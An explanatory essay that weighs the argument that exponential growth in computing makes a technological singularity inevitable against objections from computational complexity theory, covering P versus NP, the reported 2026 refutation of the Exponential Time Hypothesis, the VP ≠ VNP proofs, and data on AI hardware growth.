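# Does faster computing make a technological singularity inevitable, or can computational complexity block it?

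## What is the claim that faster computers lead to a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer predict or steer human affairs as they did before. Most accounts of it rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. Popular versions add that this loop is bound to start because computer speed has grown exponentially for decades. One reply is that some problems get harder far more quickly than computers get faster. This reply comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

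The term "singularity" is older than the argument that faster computers will lead to one. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing, about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term and found three main clusters: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction is impossible, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.

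In *Welcome to the singularity*, an article for Fortune magazine, Kahn (2026) collected statements from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic that the singularity had already begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only "in the foothills". The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the event to January 1, 2026, in an investor letter that also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Clark meant AI that speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. That could be true of 2026 even if the claim that faster computers make a runaway inevitable is false.

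### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

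This argument depends very little on speed. Good expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain's neurons, but still thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast artificial neural network whose units all operate at once. The argument depends mainly on a guess about cost. Good supposed, without offering a calculation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

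Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, also allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought this unlikely. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway, and gave psychical research as an example. The note is a rough early form of the complexity objection.

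In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend heavily on hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on how fast hardware was improving. He also expected a runaway because of speed. People outpace natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads instead of waiting for each one to play out in the world, and he argued that a machine running such simulations much faster would outpace people in the same way.

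Vinge called the singularity inevitable if it is possible, but his reason was political. He argued that automation brings such an advantage that any country banning it would just let someone else get there first. He also described how the singularity might be impossible. The brain might do far more computing than most researchers assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of it. Engineers might then fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and hardware performance would level off before a singularity occurred.

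The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the claim relies most on computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress accelerates exponentially because each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the growth to continue without it.

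In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated that date in 2024 in *The Singularity is Nearer*, along with an older forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, conversing by text as a human would. He describes the singularity as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He had not changed either date by September 2026, when the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported on his forecasts in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

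Kurzweil's later figures still show remarkable exponential growth in computing, but they don't support the part of his original law that said the growth rate was itself increasing. In 2001 he claimed that the computing power a dollar buys had once doubled every three years, then every two, and was by then doubling every year. In 2024 he gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, and wrote that a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a factor of about 262,000.

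### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite, well-defined value. Exponential growth never reaches one. The function 2^t is finite at every time t, whereas 1/(1−t) goes to infinity at t = 1. The AI researcher Toby Walsh draws this contrast in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), as the first of two "mathematical quibbles" about the idea of a technological singularity.

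| t | 2^t | 1/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |

An exponential function always takes the same time to double. Starting at t = 0, the function 1/(1−t) takes half a unit of time to double, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within one unit.

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date requires only slightly stronger feedback than exponential growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the equation dx/dt = x^a, in which x is the level of some capability and the exponent a sets how strongly that level feeds back into its own growth. With a = 1, doubling the capability doubles its rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. With a = 2 and a starting value of 1, the solution is 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Moravec (2003),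 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent between 1 and 2 also produces infinity at a finite date, but later. By his formula, growth reaches infinity at t = 10 with an exponent of 1.1, and at t = 100 with 1.01.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began by assuming that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Under this assumption, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computers produce it. He then called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. A somewhat weaker assumption still led to a singularity, but when he assumed that speed grows only in proportion to knowledge, the result was exponential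 growth.

Almost no one who predicts a technological singularity expects progress to become infinite. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite", and in 2024 that he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives several equations that reach infinity at a finite date, then sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred a "double exponential" such as exp(e^t), which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. Sandberg likewise found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. He added that an equation that reaches infinity can still describe growth well for a while, until some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

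Nothing physical grows to infinity, but that barely weakens the claim. A capability that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, too fast for any institution to keep up. Walsh's other objection is stronger. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "exponential growth in intelligence" means little until someone specifies the scale used to measure intelligence, whereas hardware, at least, has an agreed unit.

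### The argument in four steps

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each supply pieces of the inevitability argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially.
2. Enough speed makes intractable problems tractable, meaning that problems which would take too long today become solvable in a reasonable time.
3. Designing a smarter machine is one of those problems.
4. Each gain in intelligence speeds up the next.

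Each of these is plausible as a rough tendency. "Inevitable" asks for a good deal more.

For computing power, it means that growth lasts at least until the feedback loop can sustain itself. Whenever one technology reaches its limits, a successor has to be ready in time, and somebody has to pay for it. Kurzweil's five technologies show that this has happened before, but not that it has to happen again. Vinge's point about competition explains why people would keep trying, but the engineering could still fail.

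Faster computers make a problem tractable only if the work it requires does not outgrow the available computing power. If a task's work doubles with every item added, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by roughly a thousand. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, the manageable size rises by one item every sixteen months, so exponential growth in computing power yields only linear progress on such a task. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year is like a millennium. They could solve problems that need a millennium of work, but some problems need far more.

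A singularity is inevitable only if designing a smarter machine is a problem that faster computers can solve, and remains one as the machines improve. Good's definition supports part of this claim, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be or how long the design would take. People have made each generation of machines so far, which is decent evidence that the early improvements are possible and weaker evidence that the later ones are.

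Finally, the gains have to stay large. Walsh gives the counterexample of a system that improves itself forever, but each time by half as much as the time before. It never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

A person who was 90 percent sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, would be about 66 percent sure of the conclusion, which makes it likely but far from inevitable. Kurzweil's argument depends on the growth of computing power. The economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to the whole case in a 2005 review, which he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). Good's argument doesn't require that growth, so someone who thinks hardware is about to stall can still believe in an intelligence explosion driven by better designs. Refuting the speed argument would not refute that belief.

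### Walsh's complexity objection

Walsh offered six arguments against the singularity, and computational complexity is the last and one of the shortest. "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity," he wrote. He argued that exponential growth in performance is too slow for algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and that no growth in performance helps with undecidable problems. No algorithm can give the right answer to every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

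If a program plans a delivery round by trying every possible order of stops, its work grows faster than exponentially with the number of stops. Going from 20 stops to 21 multiplies the work by 21. If computer speed doubles every sixteen months, hardware takes nearly six years to catch up, and catching up with a 22nd stop takes slightly longer. Cleverer exact methods do much better, but many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every input as the problem grows.

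Walsh anticipated the objection that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, while much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. He replied that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that for some classes of problems even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions.

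This is hard to dispute for some problems, but it has a gap as an argument against a runaway, because Walsh named no such class and did not argue that designing a better learning system falls into one. The four-step argument only needs machines to solve one particular problem repeatedly and well enough, not every hard problem. Walsh's limits also apply to people, who have built computers and AI despite them. The objection does refute the unrestricted claim about speed, that enough computing power will eventually make any problem tractable.

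Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016, and said that many of his colleagues did too. But he thought it improbable that a machine would redesign itself until its intelligence grew exponentially and exceeded the human level by orders of magnitude. People might instead have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". In some fields, AI has since advanced faster than his timetable suggests. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics papers that addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. This progress is much more relevant to when machines will surpass people than to whether each improvement will then lead to further improvement.

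### The fast-thinking dog

A separate objection, that speed is not the same as intelligence, would apply even if no problem were intractable. Vinge, who believed in the singularity, used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that merely runs faster, and thought that "strong superhumanity" would be something more profound. He asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, in a dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

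Walsh used the image to argue against the singularity. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training that a higher clock speed may not replace. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

Chess is an awkward example for this side, because in chess speed did replace a lot of insight. Good remarked in 1965 that much of what looks like imagination in chess "can be reduced to routine", and a fast enough machine can do an enormous amount of routine work. The dog fails at chess because it has no procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. A computer that has such a procedure can search further when it runs faster.

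Faster computers also allow more training. Walsh himself attributed the recent advances in deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, and noted that both need more processing power. Vinge's dog example includes a qualification that people who cite it tend to omit. He wrote that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". Training is a kind of rewiring, because it changes a network and gives it abilities it lacked before.

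Trained programs can also be copied. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can load a trained program onto as many processors as it can afford. Sandberg concluded from his survey of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied, whether as AI or as emulations of human brains. For research that splits into many separate lines of work, copying may matter more than the speed of any single machine. On the doubling task described earlier, though, a thousand copies can at best divide the work a thousand ways, which again allows about ten more items.

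## What makes a problem hard for every computer, however fast?

Walsh's complexity objection requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on a computer's speed. Complexity theorists therefore count steps instead of seconds, since a faster chip finishes each step sooner but doesn't reduce the number of steps. They then ask how that number grows with the size of the problem, n, which might be the number of stops on a delivery round or the number of variables in a formula.

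### What a computer 1,000 times faster buys

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor each time n increases by one, as with 2^n. Theorists formally treat polynomial time as "efficient", partly because whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time hardly depends on the machine. Any ordinary computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in steps, so a problem that needs exponential time on a laptop also needs it on a supercomputer. Quantum computers are the only serious candidate for an exception.

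A computer that runs a billion steps per second can perform a trillion steps in about 17 minutes. The table gives the largest problem that this computer and faster ones can each finish in that time. Logarithms here and below are base 2.

| Steps for size n | Today's computer | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n² | 1 million | 32 million | 1 billion |
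| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| n^(log n) | 79 | 133 | 212 |
| 2^√n | 1,589 | 2,482 | 3,575 |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| n! (every possible order) | 14 | 17 | 19 |

In the same time, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times larger if the number of steps grows in proportion to the problem's size, n. The problem can be about 32 times larger if the steps grow as n², and 10 times larger if they grow as n³. If they grow as 2^n, as in the doubling task described earlier, the faster computer can handle only ten more items.

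Two of the rows in the table lie between polynomial and exponential. Theorists call 2^√n subexponential and n^(log n) quasi-polynomial. The quasi-polynomial rate is closer to polynomial, yet in the table the quasi-polynomial method can solve only far smaller problems. It becomes the faster method only when n passes 65,536, and by then both methods need 2^256 steps, which no computer will ever perform. Growth rates describe what happens once n is large enough, which can be far beyond any size that is useful in practice.

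### Two hard problems that are easy to check

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distances between them. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 tours. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that avoids checking every tour. Once the salesman has reached some city, the best way to finish depends only on where he is and which cities remain, not on the order of his earlier visits, so the method keeps only the best route for each combination of visited cities and current city. This takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. At a billion steps per second, a computer would need less than a second for twenty cities, which take about 400 million steps, but some 130,000 years for sixty cities, which take about 4 × 10^21.

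The other standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In the version known as 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and one assignment of values has to satisfy every clause. Engineers translate questions about circuits, timetables and software into SAT problems. A formula with 300 variables has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe.

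Proposed solutions to both problems are easy to check. Given an assignment, a computer can go through the clauses and confirm that it satisfies each one. If the salesman problem is put as a yes-or-no question, such as "is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometers?", a computer can check a proposed tour by adding up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

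*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces the P versus NP question to a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel observed that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. Stephen Cook gave the question its modern form in 1971.

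### Reductions and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists rarely prove from scratch that a problem is hard. They usually use a reduction, which translates every instance of another problem into an instance of this one. A fast method for this problem would then yield a fast method for the other.

In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding out whether Facebook has a group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to check, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than checking them.

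A short reduction connects this problem to 3-SAT. A formula with 100 clauses becomes a network of 300 people, three for each clause, where each person stands for one way of satisfying that clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, as "x is true" and "x is false" would. A group of 100 mutual friends must then contain exactly one person from each clause, and together they give an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, if the formula has a satisfying assignment, such a group exists. A fast way to find large groups of mutual friends would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

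Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, and Leonid Levin independently proved much the same result. The proof expresses the checking program as a formula. Variables record the contents of the computer's memory at each step, and clauses force each step to follow from the one before. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the checker would accept some answer.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. SAT, the travelling salesman problem and finding groups of friends are all NP-hard. According to Fortnow, there are tens of thousands of such problems, all reducible to one another, so either all of them have a polynomial-time method or none do.

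The undecidable problems that Walsh mentioned are harder than NP-hard problems such as SAT. Exhaustive search can solve SAT given enough time, but no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

### What a hardness result leaves open

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for SAT fails on some formulas, but those might be formulas that nobody needs to solve. Practical solvers handle enormous formulas every day. The theory also deals primarily with exact answers. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, finding a tour at most one percent longer than the shortest is often easier than finding the shortest.

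Perfect chess play on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. But the theorem describes how the time grows as n increases, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, where programs beat every human without playing perfectly.

Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, so Walsh's objection, applied to scheduling or routing, rests on a conjecture, though a very widely held one. Even a proof would rule out only polynomial-time methods. A method that takes n^(log n) steps would still be possible, and with it a computer 1,000 times faster could handle more than ten extra items. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P might differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks do fine on the problems people care about.

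### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

For most of the past three decades, complexity theorists have relied on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. If ETH is true, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Better methods can still lower the constant in the exponent. By 2019 researchers had reduced the number of steps from 2^n to about 1.307^n, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle 26 more variables in the same time instead of ten. But if ETH is true, no method can reduce the constant to zero.

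ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic followed with Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of an internal research version of its Claude model. Both algorithms are deterministic, and both solve a harder problem than the one in the hypothesis, because they count all the satisfying assignments instead of just detecting one. Both companies formalized their results in the proof checker Lean. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as a polynomial multiplied by

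2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

where the O allows for a constant factor. The same bound holds if each clause has four alternatives, or five, or any other fixed number.

The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks toward zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH. But the factor shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant, it is 1 at n = 65,536 and falls to a half only at n = 2^256. That is about 10^77 variables, roughly a thousandth of the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

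The slowness comes from how the method works, which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes in detail. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a table of numbers at each node and an edge carrying a string of bits between every pair. The number of satisfying assignments equals a sum over all settings of the bits, in which each term is a product of table entries. Trying every setting would gain nothing, so the algorithm rewrites part of the sum as a signed combination of simpler sums, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each extra level multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 (1/√2) but squares the number of nodes needed. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but need K⁴ nodes instead of K. The exponent falls only as 1/√(log K), which is the source of the √(log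 n) in the running time.

Neither algorithm will ever be worth running. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note on OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated that the main version of the method remains exhaustive search until the input has 2^(10^10) variables. For a variant in an appendix, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold such an input. Majdoddin estimated that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and his improvements lowered that to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He also estimated, from a lower bound he proved, that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan, however well tuned, can beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable method would need a different construction.

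Computer scientists call a method like this a galactic algorithm because it outperforms other methods only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the method will ever beat CDCL, the search technique used in practical SAT solvers.

The argument is fairly accessible. The consultant John D. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page, self-contained version a month after the announcements. Mazor and Pass said the main ideas were their own, and they used ChatGPT extensively to explore candidate constructions.

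### Which hardness survives

The refutation did not yield a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, the best general methods still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. An NP-hardness proof only requires the translation to stay polynomial, but carrying over a subexponential algorithm requires a much tighter limit on the number of variables.

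*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for a set of network problems, most of which require the chosen points to be connected. The natural translation of "connected" into clauses uses about n log n variables. Substituting that number for n in the new running time gives an exponent of around n · √(log n) · log log n, which is worse than n. Problems without such a global condition do benefit from the new running time. One example is vertex cover, which asks for the fewest street corners that need cameras for every street to be watched.

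A subexponential algorithm for everything in NP would have to solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. Fortnow judges that OpenAI's result doesn't come close to this.

The loss of ETH was still a shock, since hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) quote a *WIRED* headline that declared decades of research "irrelevant", but they disagree with it. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), an older and weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent, n · log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

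Brunner and colleagues proved that many lower bounds known under ETH also hold, with a tiny loss, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For example, when the cities are points on a flat map, known algorithms solve the travelling salesman problem in about 2^√n steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Under ETH, no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The Satisfiability Hypothesis allows for a slight improvement, but not for 2^(n^0.49) steps. This version of the problem is still NP-hard, so "NP-hard" does not mean "takes 2^n steps".

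The refutation makes no hard problem easier in practice, so the 2^n row of the table still describes what an exhaustive search gains from more speed. But the most precise form of the belief that some problems in NP are exponentially hard was wrong, after specialists had built on it for 27 years. An objection to the singularity that rests on unproved hardness has to allow for the possibility that its assumption is also false. The advance also came from a better algorithm, which nobody could have predicted from a forecast of hardware speeds.

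### The permanent and the determinant

A result in the opposite direction followed four weeks later, a proof that a problem is hard. It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n grid, both combine n! products, each taking one entry from every row and every column. The determinant subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all.

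Because of that difference in signs, subtracting one row of the grid from another leaves the determinant unchanged but changes the permanent. A computer can therefore use subtraction to clear away entries until the determinant is easy to calculate, in about n³ steps. No one has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 marks each job that a worker can do, the permanent counts the ways of giving every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

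Valiant proposed comparing the two in a simpler setting, where the only operations are addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be evaluated in a polynomial number of these operations, and it includes the determinant. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many such terms, and the permanent is among its hardest members. If VP ≠ VNP, the permanent can't be computed in a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

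Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. 新智元 reported that the two releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, and described Anthropic's as a 70-page paper with 73,000 lines of Lean and no human author. Before then, nobody in more than forty years had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² log n operations. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor".

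Again leaving out the constant, that expression can also be written as n raised to the cube root of log n. The power is 2 at n = 256, 3 at n = 134 million and 4 at n = 2^64. It grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it remains far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds hold in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, because there plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

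None of this proves P ≠ NP. In *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum*, Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) describe P versus NP as a question about the power of asking whether some solution exists, and VP versus VNP as a question about the power of adding up a value over all the candidates. More importantly, a real program can do things that an algebraic computation can't, such as inspecting individual digits and choosing its next step accordingly. The proofs don't rule out such a program computing permanents of whole numbers quickly.

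Fortnow illustrates the gap between the Boolean and algebraic settings with two problems. It is NP-hard to decide whether a formula made of ands and ors can ever be true, even if the formula is very shallow. A computer can easily check whether an algebraic formula ever gives a nonzero value by trying random numbers. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year "for now", but saw in it no technique for handling the full power of computation.

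### How near is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Three theorems about proof methods explain why the question has resisted for so long. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) dates them to 1975, 1994 and 2008.

The 1975 barrier, relativization, concerns arguments that would still work if every computer had access to a black box that instantly answers certain questions. P equals NP with some boxes but not with others, so no such argument can settle whether P equals NP. This rules out using diagonalization by itself, a technique that constructs a problem every fast program gets wrong on at least one input.

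The natural proofs barrier of 1994 applies to arguments that rely on a common, easily recognized property of hard functions. Such a property would also distinguish truly random numbers from the output of pseudorandom generators, which would break generators that most experts believe are secure. Algebrization, the 2008 barrier, extends the relativization barrier to arguments that also use certain algebraic tools.

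In June 2026, according to the same report, Fortnow advised people trying to settle P versus NP to start by proving that no method solves SAT in n² steps. He said they would fail at that too, which illustrates how far researchers are from a proof.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs should avoid the natural proofs barrier because both end in a diagonalization. In the ordinary setting of P versus NP, though, diagonalization must be combined with other techniques to overcome the relativization barrier.

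Aaronson, a complexity theorist who has written a long survey of the problem, had been 97 percent confident that P ≠ NP. He lowered that to 95 percent when ETH was disproved and raised it to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Both results were major, but these small changes seem about right, because a galactic algorithm for 3-SAT is weak evidence that a fast one exists, and a lower bound on additions and multiplications is weak evidence that none does.

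Aaronson changed his mind much more about when a proof might arrive. In a post the next day, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". His reason was OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows essentially as n^2.25 and no slower. An algorithm matching that rate had come out in October. The lower bound surprised him because he had never expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP itself.

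Fortnow is as sure as Aaronson that P ≠ NP, and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In a December 3 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he argued that a proof has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and nobody understands why neural networks work as well as they do. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that earlier generations could have said the same about problems that have since been solved.

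When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer, and that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it tried. Within seven weeks, two companies had settled the question's best-known algebraic analogue. Fortnow admits on Computational Complexity that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. His account of the obstacles is persuasive, but "not in my lifetime" is a bold forecast to draw from it. Aaronson feels that a proof is near, but he doesn't offer a route to one.

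By early December nobody had published a proof in either direction. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that the companies are withholding results that affect encryption. Aaronson said on November 25 that he was virtually certain they had at least one unpublished breakthrough against codes now in use, but much less confident about what it was.

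## How much can faster hardware still add?

The argument that a singularity is inevitable starts from exponential growth in computing power, which continues in 2026. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. But more than half of this growth comes from buying more chips, and the rest from better ones.

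### Better chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the combined performance of all those sold in a quarter by the amount spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this figure grew by about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, a little slower than the sixteen months Kurzweil gave in 2024. Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, so growth over this longer period also averaged about 49 percent a year.

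If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and better chips account for a factor of 1.49, spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. By other measures, money and electricity account for even more of the growth. The computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record power capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025 and roughly quadrupled their computing power each year.

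| What grew | Computing power, per year | Money or electricity, per year | Left over for better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.7× (money) | 1.5× |
| Training of leading language models | 5× | 3.5× (money) | 1.4× |
| Largest AI data center | 3.3× | 2.3× (electricity) | 1.4× |
| OpenAI's data centers | 4× | 3× (electricity) | 1.3× |

The last column is consistent even though the rows cover different periods and two different inputs. Hardware improves by a third to a half each year, and any growth beyond that comes from building more hardware.

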